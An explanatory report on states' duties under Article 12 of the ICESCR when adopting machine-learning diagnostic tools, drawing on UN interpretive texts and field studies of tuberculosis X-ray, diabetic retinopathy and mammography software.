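# The right to health and machine-learning diagnostic tools: what states owe under Article 12 of the ICESCR

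## What Article 12 says, who is bound, and what a diagnostic tool does

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the Covenant, or ICESCR) is the fullest treaty statement of the human right to health. The UN General Assembly adopted the Covenant in December 1966, and it entered into force in January 1976. States that join it take on duties about medical care and the things health depends on, such as clean water, safe food and housing. Machine-learning diagnostic tools are programs that have learned from past cases to detect, grade or suggest a disease from images, signals, records or text. Article 12 bears on a state's choice to buy, permit, regulate or do without such tools.

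Suppose a health ministry runs rural clinics that have X-ray machines but no radiologists to read the images. A nurse takes a chest X-ray of a man who has coughed for a month and sends it to a provincial hospital, where someone may read it in two weeks. A company now offers the ministry software that scores a chest X-ray for signs of tuberculosis in under a minute. The ministry could buy it for every clinic, let clinics buy it themselves, spend the money on laboratory tests instead, or wait for better evidence. The Covenant mentions none of these options, but it does limit how the ministry may choose among them.

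### The treaty text and the states it binds

In Article 12(1), the states that have joined the Covenant (the states parties) recognise everyone's right to enjoy "the highest attainable standard of physical and mental health". Article 12(2) lists four kinds of step they must take toward it, two of which matter for the clinics. Article 12(2)(c) concerns "the prevention, treatment and control of epidemic, endemic, occupational and other diseases", which plainly include tuberculosis. Article 12(2)(d) concerns conditions "which would assure to all medical service and medical attention" when people fall sick. The article does not use the word "diagnosis", but the need for it follows, since nobody can treat or control tuberculosis without first finding out who has it. The word "all" in 12(2)(d) also matters, because a radiologist in the capital does little for the man with the cough.

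Article 2 of the Covenant requires a state to take steps, to the maximum of its available resources, toward full realisation of the right to health over time, and to guarantee the right without discrimination.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights (the Committee, or CESCR), a body of eighteen independent experts, monitors the treaty. Its *Report on the seventy-fifth and seventy-sixth sessions* (2025) counted 172 states parties in September 2024, and Saint Kitts and Nevis acceded that November. In February 2026 Committee member Ludovic Hennebel put the number at 173, according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Holds Annual Meeting with States* (2026). The United States is not a party. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, in its entry *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, gives 5 October 1977 as the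 date of the American signature and lists no ratification. Andorra, Comoros, Cuba and Palau have also only signed. Under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet owe the duties in Article 12. Kenya, which acceded in 1972, owes those duties wherever the software in its clinics was made.

States can join the Covenant without accepting every provision as written, and more than fifty have attached reservations or declarations. Most of these concern subjects far from health, but some could still affect access to care. The Bahamas declared in 2008 that it does not read the ban on discrimination by national origin as automatically giving foreigners the same rights as its own nationals, so a migrant seeking care there may face a legal objection that a citizen would not.

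### The Committee and General Comment 14

The treaty leaves "attainable" and much else undefined. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights fills the gaps in two ways. It reviews states one at a time. A government sends a report, the Committee's experts question its delegation in public, and they then publish conclusions with three recommendations for action within 24 months. The Committee also writes general comments, each of which interprets part of the Covenant for all states at once. The one on Article 12 is *General Comment No. 14* (2000).

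General Comment 14 is not legally binding. The UN's Economic and Social Council set up the Committee in 1985, and the Covenant gives it no power to make law. States parties never voted on the comment. In places the Committee signals that it is giving its own interpretation, with phrases such as "in the Committee's view". Some governments want more restraint, and at the February 2026 meeting a delegate objected that general comments should not interpret the Covenant expansively. The objection has some basis, since Article 12 is a little over a hundred words long and General Comment 14 fills many pages.

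General Comment 14 still carries weight, for practical reasons. The Committee based it on years of examining states' reports and uses the same terms when it questions governments. Courts and other UN experts have borrowed its vocabulary, and no other interpretation of Article 12 is as detailed or as widely used. A ministry's lawyer may fairly argue that it goes too far on some point, but ignoring it is harder, because the Committee that wrote it also reviews the country.

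### What the right contains

The Committee states in General Comment 14 that the right to health is a right of access to the facilities, goods, services and conditions needed to reach the highest attainable standard of health, not a right to be healthy. No state can ensure good health, because genes, individual susceptibility and risky ways of living all play a part. The "highest attainable" standard is limited by both the person's biological and social starting point and the state's resources. The drafting history supports this reading, since the General Assembly committee that drafted Article 12 chose not to adopt the World Health Organization's definition of health, a state of "complete physical, mental and social well-being".

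A state does not breach Article 12 merely because the software misses the coughing man's tuberculosis, since radiologists miss cases too. But if the ministry put the software into every clinic without finding out how often it misses cases, the complaint is about the service the ministry set up, and the right covers such services.

The Committee divides the right into freedoms and entitlements. Freedoms protect people from interference and include control over one's own body and freedom from medical treatment or experimentation without consent. A ministry that tested unproven software on clinic patients without telling them would infringe the second of these freedoms. Entitlements are chiefly claims to a system of health protection that gives people an equal opportunity to enjoy the highest attainable level of health. Patients are entitled to a working system, but whether they can ever be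 entitled to a particular piece of software within it is disputed.

The Committee judges health facilities, goods and services by four elements, and how each applies depends on conditions in the country. Availability means having enough working clinics, equipment, medicines and trained staff. Accessibility means that everyone can use these without discrimination, reach them safely, afford them, and get information about health. Acceptability means that care respects medical ethics, confidentiality and people's culture, and takes account of gender and age. Quality means that care is scientifically and medically appropriate, which requires skilled staff and approved equipment. Software can do well on one element and badly on another. For example, putting it in every clinic improves availability, but its quality remains uncertain if nobody has checked its accuracy on those clinics' patients.

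States also owe three kinds of duty. The duty to respect requires the state not to interfere with the right, for example by denying some groups equal access to care or misrepresenting health information. The duty to protect requires it to stop others from interfering, and the Committee expressly includes controlling how third parties market medical equipment. The duty to fulfil requires positive measures, such as laws, budgets and trained staff, and extends to providing a service directly when people cannot obtain it themselves for reasons beyond their control. Patients at a clinic hours from the nearest radiologist are close to a typical example. Only states are parties to the Covenant and accountable for complying with it, so the company selling the software is not, though the Committee holds that private businesses also have responsibilities regarding the right.

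### From an X-ray to a flag

A developer begins with labelled cases, such as thousands of chest X-rays, each marked to show whether the patient has tuberculosis. The label may come from a laboratory test of the patient's sputum or from radiologists who looked at the image. A program that learns from radiologists' readings picks up their mistakes along with their skill. In training, a computer works through the images many times and adjusts the program's internal numbers, often millions of them, until images labelled "tuberculosis" tend to get high scores and the rest low ones. Nobody writes a rule such as "look for a cavity in the upper lung". The developer then tests the program on labelled cases that it did not learn from.

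In the clinic, the program turns a new X-ray into a score, say between 0 and 1. A score of 0.7 means that the program rates the image as more suspicious than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily that the patient has a 70 per cent chance of tuberculosis. Somebody, usually the developer or the buyer, has therefore chosen a threshold. The program shows a flag only if the score reaches that threshold, and the nurse then sends the patient for a sputum test.

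Take 100 patients with a cough, and suppose that later laboratory tests find tuberculosis in 10 of them and rule it out in 90. With the threshold at 0.6, the program flags 8 of the 10 sick patients and 9 of the 90 others. Sensitivity is the share of sick people whom the test flags, so here it is 8 divided by 10, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. The program cleared 81 of 90, which is 90 per cent. The same program with other thresholds might perform like this (the numbers are invented, but the pattern is general):

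| Threshold | Flagged, of 10 with tuberculosis | Flagged, of 90 without | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5 | 2 | 50% | 98% |
| 0.6 | 8 | 9 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 9 | 27 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 54 | 100% | 40% |

Every row describes the same software and the same patients. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 finds one more person with tuberculosis and raises 18 more false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.2 finds the last person with the disease and raises another 27. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 spares seven people a needless test but sends three more people with tuberculosis home untreated, and they may infect their families.

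The right threshold depends on conditions outside the software, such as laboratory capacity. At a threshold of 0.6 the clinic must run 17 sputum tests for every 100 patients, and at 0.2 it must run 64. If the laboratory can manage only 20, the clinic won't achieve the high sensitivity in the bottom row in practice. Neither Article 12 nor General Comment 14 specifies an acceptable sensitivity, and the Committee allows each state a margin of discretion over which measures suit its circumstances. Setting the threshold is still a public health decision, and a ministry that accepts the seller's default leaves that decision to the seller.

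Sensitivity and specificity also do not measure how often a flag is right, which a nurse would want to know. Among the 100 coughing patients, with the threshold at 0.6, 8 of the 17 flags are correct, nearly half. If the ministry uses the same setting to screen 1,000 people without symptoms, 10 of whom again have tuberculosis, the program finds 8 of them. It also flags 10 per cent of the other 990, which is 99 people, so only 8 of the 107 flags are correct, about one in thirteen. The seller can truthfully quote 80 and 90 per cent for both groups if those figures hold among people without symptoms. But they may well fall, because early disease is harder to see and because the people screened may differ from those in the training data, a difference that specialists call dataset shift.

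General-purpose AI models that answer in sentences may show no score and may answer the same question differently on another day. A ministry can still test them in the same basic way, by running cases with known answers more than once and counting the misses and false alarms.

### What UN bodies have said about AI and health

General Comment 14 predates the current generation of diagnostic software and does not mention AI. Its closest passage is the Committee's interpretation of Article 12(2)(c), which says that disease control refers to states' individual and joint efforts to, among other things, make "relevant technologies" available and improve the monitoring of epidemics and the collection of data broken down by group. The Committee's interpretation of Article 12(2)(d) includes regular screening programmes. X-ray software for tuberculosis fits easily under both passages. The Committee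 did not explain what makes a technology "relevant", but it would be hard to call a tool relevant if it performs badly on local patients.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights addressed AI by name twenty years later, in *General comment No. 25* (2020), on science and the Covenant. It asked states to develop mechanisms to ensure that "autonomous intelligent systems" avoid discrimination, that their decisions can be explained and that someone can be held accountable. It also asked states to legally require companies, above all big technology companies, to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process of finding, preventing and accounting for their own harm to human rights. The Committee wanted this process to cover discrimination in both the data that AI systems use and the results they produce. It added that separate national responses would leave gaps in the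 regulation of technologies that cross borders.

General Comment 25 does not quite connect AI with health care. In its passage on emerging technologies, the Committee illustrates the promise of AI with productivity in industry and services, and takes its medical example from biotechnology. The passage on health covers medicines, patents, research risks and a broad duty to make the best available applications of science accessible. A lawyer can reasonably combine the two passages to argue for a rule on AI in diagnosis, but General Comment 25 does not state that rule itself.

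*Digital innovation, technologies and the right to health* (Mofokeng, 2023) is the closest a UN human rights expert has come to doing this work. Tlaleng Mofokeng wrote it as Special Rapporteur on the right to health, an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. Special Rapporteurs have no formal role under the Covenant, and their reports do not bind states.

Mofokeng goes through the four elements in turn. On availability, she writes that remote care can ease shortages of health workers in countries that many of them have left. But she notes that some 2.9 billion people were still offline in 2021, 96 per cent of them in developing countries. On accessibility, she warns that services which require a national identity document can shut out poor people, older people and people with disabilities. One organisation told her that some people had stopped seeking HIV treatment after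 the authorities tied it to a biometric identity system. She also cautions that adopting digital tools should not lead to divestment from medical facilities, including rural ones. That warning applies to the ministry with the X-ray machines, which could easily treat the software as a reason never to hire a radiologist. On acceptability, she discusses language and design, citing a free health hotline in Ghana that worked in nine national languages after consultation with young people.

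Mofokeng discusses diagnosis mainly under quality. She calls for AI tools in medical diagnostics to follow principles of non-discrimination, "in part to ensure quality", and so treats unequal accuracy as a defect in the care itself. She mentions that rural networks in the United Kingdom had used AI to recognise signs of cancer, with support from the National Health Service. Her most useful material for a buyer concerns digital contact tracing. Health officials introduced it early in the COVID-19 pandemic on the basis of mathematical models, with little field evidence that it worked, and two years later study findings conflicted on whether it had.

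Her recommendations are firmer than the Committee's. She says that states and businesses should carry out due diligence when they acquire, develop, deploy and operate AI systems, and that reviews of design and implementation should be binding. She observes that biases in medical data can make marginalised groups invisible, and that digitisation can be expensive and draw money away from other priorities. But her report covers digital health as a whole, from telemedicine to period-tracking apps, and has only a few sentences on AI in diagnosis. Much of her evidence comes from submissions by governments and advocacy groups, and she gives no accuracy figure for any diagnostic tool. The X-ray ministry could take good questions from her report but would need another source for a tool's sensitivity.

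Mofokeng draws on two texts by other UN agencies that address AI in health more directly but do not interpret the Covenant. The World Health Organization warned in 2021 that AI could shift care to unregulated settings and providers. UNESCO recommends that states regulate health-related AI so that it is safe, effective and "scientifically and medically proven".

In September 2025 the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights adopted *General comment No. 27*, on the environmental dimension of sustainable development. In *The Unforgivable Silence of the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights*, Javier Surasky criticizes it for leaving out digital technologies and AI. He argues that the Committee should have addressed the energy and water that AI consumes and the use of algorithms to distribute climate assistance, and he wants an interpretative note or a new general comment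 to fill the gap. He calls the omission complete in one place and "almost total" in another. It matters less for diagnostic tools than his title suggests, because a comment on the environment was not the natural place to address them, but his concern that states lack guidance on AI applies to health as well.

In February 2026 the Committee held "an initial reflection on artificial intelligence and economic, social and cultural rights", according to UN Geneva's *Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights Concludes Seventy-Ninth Session* (2026). UN Geneva's *Opening of the 79th Session* (2026) records that a UN official recommended a report on AI and creativity by the Special Rapporteur on cultural rights. The general comment now in preparation is about armed conflict. The treaty bodies are also short of money. They lost more than 30 per cent of their meeting time in 2025, and the official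 expected a cut of 40 per cent in 2026. A general comment on AI, let alone one on AI in medicine, is unlikely to come soon.

The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, whose office supports the Committee, moved faster, publishing a study on 18 June 2026 of states' human rights obligations throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026) summarises the study. The study centres on human rights due diligence, as did the Committee's request to states six years earlier.

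## Availability and access: whether the tools reach people who had no diagnosis

The Committee's tests for availability and accessibility, in paragraph 12 of General Comment 14, are easy to apply to a diagnostic tool. Accessibility covers non-discrimination, physical access, affordability and access to information.

Before buying the software, the ministry with X-ray machines and no radiologists would therefore need to know whether each clinic has a working digital machine, reliable power and, if the program needs one, a network connection. It would also need to know whether the man with the cough can get to the clinic, and then to wherever the laboratory and the medicines are, and who pays for the X-ray, the sputum test and the bus fare. It should check, too, whether anyone tells him what it means if the software flags his X-ray, and whether he gets treatment if he has tuberculosis.

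These questions apply a non-binding interpretation, but the last one also has a basis in the treaty itself. Article 12(2)(c) lists treatment and control of disease alongside prevention, so a programme that finds tuberculosis and leaves it untreated has done only part of what the article describes.

### Reading chest X-rays for tuberculosis

An estimated 10.6 million people fell ill with tuberculosis in 2025, and health services diagnosed and reported 8.4 million of them, according to *WHO report* (Smith, 2026), a summary of the World Health Organization's latest global figures. The other 2.2 million include people who were diagnosed but never entered in the national register, so fewer than 2.2 million went undiagnosed. That number is still very large, and many undiagnosed people live where nobody is trained to read an X-ray.

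In 2021 WHO recommended that programmes may use software in place of human readers to interpret digital chest X-rays in people aged 15 and over. The recommendation covers screening, which looks for tuberculosis in people who have not sought care for it, and triage, which picks out those who need a confirmatory test. It is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO (2025) kept this wording in its guidelines on tuberculosis and comorbidities.

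The latest revision changed the list of products. WHO had based its 2021 decision on three products, and many others had since come on the market. In 2024 it invited manufacturers to submit their software for independent evaluation, and in June 2025 it announced that six products met its standards, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). People who screen positive should still have a confirmatory test before starting treatment. WHO still does not recommend the software for anyone under 15, which excludes a sizeable group, since children made up 11 per cent of those who fell ill with TB in 2025, more than a million.

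Among adults the potential gain is considerable. Researchers in Yichang, China, ran one program on the stored X-rays of 93,319 patients from 39 county and township facilities and compared its results with the radiologists' original reports. Of the 273 patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis, the software flagged 229 (83.9 per cent) and the radiologists had identified 70 (25.6 per cent), according to *AI-Powered Chest X-Ray for Diagnosing Pulmonary Tuberculosis*. Nobody was treated sooner, because the software read the images only afterwards, in some cases years later. The comparison also leaves out anyone whose tuberculosis was never confirmed by a laboratory.

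Pakistan put such software into vans with digital X-ray machines. A van parked at a site for a day, and staff encouraged people in the neighbourhood to come. They asked anyone with a suspicious X-ray or symptoms for a sputum sample. Zaidi, Horton and Esmail (2026), in *Treatment outcomes of individuals with tuberculosis*, followed the people diagnosed between 2017 and 2020. Of 1,023,488 people screened, 7,381 started treatment. The programme did well on physical access because people could be screened without a referral or a journey. But there was no comparison group, so we don't know how many of the 7,381 would have reached a doctor anyway.

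More than half of them, 4,104, started treatment without laboratory confirmation. About 2,100 had tested negative and 1,800 could not produce enough sputum to test, so doctors treated them based on their X-rays or symptoms. Zaidi and colleagues think many had too few bacteria for the test to detect, but concede that some might have recovered without treatment. Those patients may have taken months of medication without benefit.

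Treatment succeeded for 75 per cent of the patients, against a national average of 92 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair because the other 25 per cent includes people who transferred to another site or moved on to treatment for drug-resistant disease. Without them the figure rises to about 79 per cent. Most of the rest (1,181 people, or 16 per cent) dropped out, meaning they had no record of collecting their medicines for the full course. Patients whom a van finds early may feel well and see little reason to continue, especially if no test has confirmed the disease. Although the van came to them, patients had to travel to a treatment centre for follow-up, which may have been harder for women.

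### Who pays, and for what

The software itself is cheap. *Comparative cost analysis of community-based tuberculosis screening* (Harkare, Verjans and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs of a campaign that screened 20,023 adults in South Africa and Lesotho from 2022 to 2024. Each software reading cost $0.80 and each confirmatory laboratory test $10.51. The whole campaign cost about $20 per person screened, so the reading made up about 4 per cent of the total. The campaign found 72 cases, at a cost of $5,454 each.

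Staff accounted for more than half of spending in South Africa. In Lesotho, where teams moved often between small mountain villages, vehicle hire alone accounted for more than a third. Licences were the smallest expense, so a ministry that budgets only for them would leave most of the cost unfunded. Screening 100,000 people at the same rate of disease would not have made each case much cheaper to find, but screening where tuberculosis was more common would have. If 1 per cent of those screened had the disease, the cost per case would fall to $2,887.

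*Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review of the field, cites a 2021 estimate that software triage reduced costs by 19 to 37 per cent at a tuberculosis clinic in Karachi. The patients there already had symptoms and were HIV-negative, so the estimate does not apply to vans in Lesotho.

These are all costs to the health service, whereas General Comment 14's affordability requirement concerns costs to patients. Smith reports that, across 41 national surveys, 47 per cent of households affected by tuberculosis had medical and indirect costs above a fifth of their annual income. A free X-ray read instantly by software removes the first bill, but patients still face fares and lost wages in the months that follow. The Committee's requirement that poorer households not carry a disproportionate burden covers those later costs too.

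Capacity can also determine whom the software flags. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes how the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières screened 14,739 people in Tondo, a poor and crowded part of Manila, and found 633 with tuberculosis. The team began with a threshold of 25 out of 100, which matched the on-site radiologists' earlier referral rate of 35 per cent. When referrals rose to 37.5 per cent, the team raised the threshold to 28, and some months later to 32. Referrals then fell below 25 per cent, and the share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell from 4.9 to 4.2 per cent.

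That is seven fewer people per thousand. The higher threshold may have missed some people with tuberculosis, or the disease may have been less common in the later crowd. These explanations are hard to separate when people below the threshold get no test. The team's decision to raise the threshold was reasonable, since an overloaded laboratory delays everyone's results. But it made the tool, though still available to all, somewhat less likely to find each person with tuberculosis, and a ministry that raises its threshold should record that it has done so.

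### From a flag to a recovery

Patients drop out at every step between an X-ray and a cure, whether a person or a machine reads the X-ray. In a Vietnamese partnership between public and private providers, 1,423,818 people had chest X-rays between 2020 and 2023, according to *A public–private partnership for facility-based tuberculosis screening using chest radiographs, Viet Nam*. Of these, 165,679 had X-rays that suggested tuberculosis, and 141,220 of them had the confirmatory test. Doctors diagnosed 29,904 patients in all, and 27,110 began treatment. Even in this strong programme, more than 24,000 people with suspicious X-rays never had the test.

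Community workers in a Mozambican programme screened 4.6 million people for tuberculosis symptoms without any software. The largest loss came before referral, when 15.5 per cent of those with suspected tuberculosis dropped out because they declined to give sputum or go to a clinic. Of the 77,584 people eventually diagnosed, 11,312 did not start treatment, largely because results were not ready on the same day, according to *Gaps in HIV testing among people with presumptive TB in Mozambique*.

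Together these programmes give enough figures to follow an imagined group of 100 people with tuberculosis who come for an X-ray. Suppose the software flags 90 of them, 85.2 per cent of those flagged have the confirmatory test, as in Viet Nam, and the test misses nobody. Suppose also that 85.4 per cent of those confirmed start treatment, as in Mozambique, and that treatment succeeds for 75 per cent of those who start, as in Pakistan. No country has exactly this chain, but each rate comes from a real programme. The other rows change one link at a time.

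| Of 100 people with tuberculosis who are screened | Flagged | Tested | Start treatment | Treated successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates as above | 90 | 77 | 65 | 49 |
| Software misses nobody | 100 | 85 | 73 | 55 |
| Treatment succeeds for 92%, Pakistan's national average | 90 | 77 | 65 | 60 |
| Laboratory can test only 20 of those flagged | 90 | 20 | 17 | 13 |

Perfect software would add five or six successful treatments, while treatment support at the level Pakistan already achieves for its other patients would add eleven. If the laboratory can run only 20 tests, the quality of the software hardly matters. If only 40 of the 100 come to be screened, every figure in the first three rows falls to two fifths of its value. "Treated successfully" is a generous label, since in Pakistan it included anyone with a record of collecting medicines every month, whether or not a final test showed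 that the bacteria had gone.

A large randomised trial of lung cancer diagnosis in England found the same bottleneck in a much richer health system. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, software moved suspicious images to the front of the reporting queue. The median wait for a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but the median wait for the next step, a CT scan, was 53 days with or without the software. Lung cancer diagnosis took 44 days with it and 46 without, a difference that chance could easily explain.

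In an earlier, smaller study, some of the same researchers had radiographers, the staff who take the images, read each X-ray immediately and send suspicious cases for a CT scan that day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. In the software trial, only 172 patients had their CT scan on the day of the X-ray. Woznitza and colleagues suggest that the hospitals could neither report X-rays immediately nor arrange the next test quickly enough, and they advise against using AI to reorder the queue in this setting.

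Moving the later step closer to the patient can have a much bigger effect. A trial at 29 health facilities in Tanzania and Mozambique, which did not involve AI, randomly assigned clinics either to test sputum on site or to send samples away. At clinics that tested on site, 125 of 152 people with confirmed tuberculosis (82.2 per cent) began treatment the day they arrived, compared with 5 of 150 at the other clinics, according to *An extended cost-effectiveness analysis of decentralised TB diagnostic testing*. Starting treatment the same day does not guarantee recovery, but on-site testing reduced the same kind of delay that led the Mozambican programme to lose so many patients.

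Newer tests may also help people who cannot produce sputum, including 1,808 of those treated in Pakistan. The second edition of WHO's guidelines on tuberculosis diagnosis recommends both a class of tests for use near the patient and tongue swabs as a sample. A ministry buying X-ray software would benefit from pricing the tests and swabs at the same time.

Few studies of the software measure whether more people get treated, which is the outcome that matters most for Article 12. A randomised trial in eight areas around Kampala, Uganda, does measure this. It compares sending X-ray vans to public places with parking them beside the local health facility, and its main measure is the number of people who start treatment in each area, according to *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB*. The software used in the trial gives its result within about two minutes.

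### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until sight is at risk, and laser treatment or injections work best before then. People with diabetes therefore need regular retinal photographs and someone to grade them. As with tuberculosis, patients need screening, specialists are scarce and readings take a long time, but people with diabetes are usually already in contact with a clinic.

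Clinics in Thailand were an early test of Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Nurses there photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software graded an image in minutes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) draws on observations of nurses using the software and interviews with them at eleven clinics. In the first six months, the software rejected 21 per cent of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many clinics had no room they could darken properly, and the developers had designed the software to reject unclear images rather than risk grading them wrongly.

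When the software rejected an image, the patient was referred to a specialist at another hospital, which for some meant a long trip and a lost day's work. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part for that reason. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. On one screening day the internet failed for two hours, and the nurses saw 100 patients instead of about 200. In General Comment 14's terms, the software made grading more available but made the service harder to reach and more expensive for some patients.

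The software remained accurate in primary care. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme*, tested it prospectively on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It detected 91.4 per cent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 per cent for the retina specialists who read the same images. Specificity was about 95 per cent for both. The software therefore made good referral decisions, but saving a patient's sight still depended on the patient travelling to the referral appointment.

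In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy on Referral Service Uptake in a Low-Resource Setting*, Mathenge and colleagues (2022) tested whether people in Rwanda were more likely to attend a referral if they got their screening result instantly. They randomised 275 people with diabetes who needed a referral. One group got the software's result and the referral on the spot, and the other heard three to five days later, after a human had graded the images. In the first group 70 of 136 people (51.5 per cent) went to the eye clinic, compared with 55 of 139 (39.6 per cent) in the second. Nearly half of those who got the instant result still did not go. The difference between the groups is only just statistically significant by the usual test. It probably also reflects speed more than anything specific to software, since a trained grader in the room could have told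 patients just as quickly.

Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran the ACCESS trial at an American diabetes centre and found a larger effect on screening itself. They randomised 164 patients aged 8 to 21 to either a software eye examination during their ordinary appointment or the usual referral elsewhere. All of the first group had the examination, compared with 22 per cent of the second. Of the 25 patients with abnormal results, 16 saw an eye specialist. A well-staffed clinic in a rich country is a favourable setting, but examining patients where they already are should help elsewhere too. Both trials counted visits and were not designed to find out whether fewer people lost their sight.

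The two trials also bear on information accessibility. A result is of little use to patients who never hear it or do not learn where to go next, and telling them while they are still in the clinic appears to help. A ministry could achieve much of this by paying a nurse to explain each result and book the next appointment.

### The digital divide at the clinic and at home

The digital divide limits access differently depending on where a tool runs. For software on an X-ray van or a clinic computer, the state can supply the equipment, power and any connection needed at that one place. When a tool works through the patient's own phone, the patient has to supply them. Mofokeng cites a 2020 estimate that 300 million fewer women than men use the internet on a mobile phone, and names rural people, older people, people with impaired sight and ethnic minorities among those who may lack a smartphone,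 Wi-Fi or airtime. The gap between women and men may have changed since 2020.

She also recognises that remote care can cost patients less than a visit, once travel and unpaid time off work are counted. She notes too that some young people who had faced discrimination in clinics told researchers that anonymous online services had helped them get care. But a health service that relies mainly on digital technology can shut out people who already struggled to reach it. States therefore have reason to keep another route open for patients without phones, and to count who uses each route. Whether the tool is equally accurate for different groups of patients is a separate question.

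### Projects that leave a health system weaker

Mofokeng's caution against divestment covers clinic buildings, services and the underlying determinants of health, including clean water and sanitation. Her report gives no example of a government closing a facility because it had bought diagnostic software, so she is warning about an incentive. Software that costs less than a dollar a reading strengthens that incentive.

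Williams (2020), in *A Health Rights Impact Assessment Guide for Artificial Intelligence Projects*, argues that a failed project can harm other health services by drawing away their workers, overloading laboratories and supply chains, or absorbing money that core services needed. She thinks the risk is greatest where health systems are already weak, and that projects funded from abroad are especially prone to fail. She gives the example of an app that detects skin cancer, which does nothing for the right to health if no treatment is available.

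Williams's remedy is 24 questions to answer before a project starts. They include whether the project would take staff or resources from other services, and whether the older service will stay open for people the new one cannot reach. Others ask who will pay after the pilot, whether that cost is in the budget, and whether patients will pay fees. The list is practical, and a ministry could work through it in a few weeks. The evidence behind it is weaker, because Williams reports no new data on AI projects and relies on the general record of failed development schemes and her earlier work on aid-funded health projects in Papua New Guinea.

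Few countries could ever start a new service if, as she holds, every component of a health system must be working well before the service can be equitably available. Adding one component sometimes fixes problems in another, as on-site testing did in Tanzania and Mozambique. Drawing on interviews and observation, Carnimeo reports in *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* that health workers in Tondo said the software let them screen more people and lightened their workload, although they found the change of roles hard at first and needed technical support.

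The campaign in South Africa and Lesotho supports both sides. Because the teams were already in the villages, they also offered tests for HIV, high blood pressure and diabetes. They diagnosed 61 people with HIV, and 3,404 screened positive for one of the other conditions, at an average extra cost of about $59 per positive result. The campaign found 72 cases of tuberculosis, so the added results make the van look like much better value. But they also send more than 3,400 people to local clinics for further tests and possibly lifelong medicines, which the $59 does not cover. If the clinics cannot take them, Williams's warning applies even though the project met its own goals.

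Williams also states the legal duty more strictly than the Committee does, writing that governments must ensure health systems are never weakened. In General Comment 14, the Committee strongly presumes that steps backward are not allowed, but it lets a state try to justify one after considering the alternatives. On the Committee's reading, a ministry that moved two nurses from vaccination to an X-ray van would not automatically breach Article 12, but it would have to show why it moved them and what happened to the vaccinations.

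## Quality: what evidence a state should have before and after it adopts a tool

Under the quality test in paragraph 12(d) of General Comment 14, the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights calls for medically appropriate care, with skilled staff and "scientifically approved and unexpired" drugs and equipment. The paragraph does not mention clinical trials of software, so any more specific requirement for diagnostic tools is an inference that a ministry could dispute.

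Equipment is hardly medically appropriate if nobody knows whether patients do better with it, and in paragraph 12(c) the Committee also wants services designed to improve the health of the people who use them. A ministry therefore has reason to ask for evidence about patients as well as a good score on stored images. The standard's application depends on local conditions, so the ministry also has reason to try a tool on the patients and machines in its own clinics. The word "unexpired" is useful too, because a drug that worked when the ministry bought it may later be worthless, and so may software if the patients, the machines or the program itself change.

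### Breast screening, where the evidence is strongest

Some of the best evidence for any diagnostic tool comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and helped radiologists look for suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

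*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnostic performance, reports that radiologists with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, and that their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. A higher detection rate can include overdiagnosis, which is the detection of tumours that would never have made the woman ill and leads to treatment she did not need. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, either because screening missed them or because they grew quickly afterwards.

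*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the control group. Chance could explain the difference. But the trial was designed to show that the software was not much worse, defined as no more than 20 per cent more interval cancers, and the data ruled out an increase of more than 18 per cent. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with the software and 73.8 per cent without it, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

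The rise in sensitivity is a little less impressive than it looks, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, harmless ones included. In a screening programme, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which for the software group is 6.4 divided by 7.95, or 80.5 per cent. The software group had 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 found at screening but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 1.2 are presumably cancers that the control group's radiologists will find at the next screening, in which case the software brought the diagnosis forward. Others may be overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. It is reassuring that the gain in sensitivity came from invasive cancers, the more dangerous kind, and that fewer of the interval cancers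 in the software group were invasive (75 against 89).

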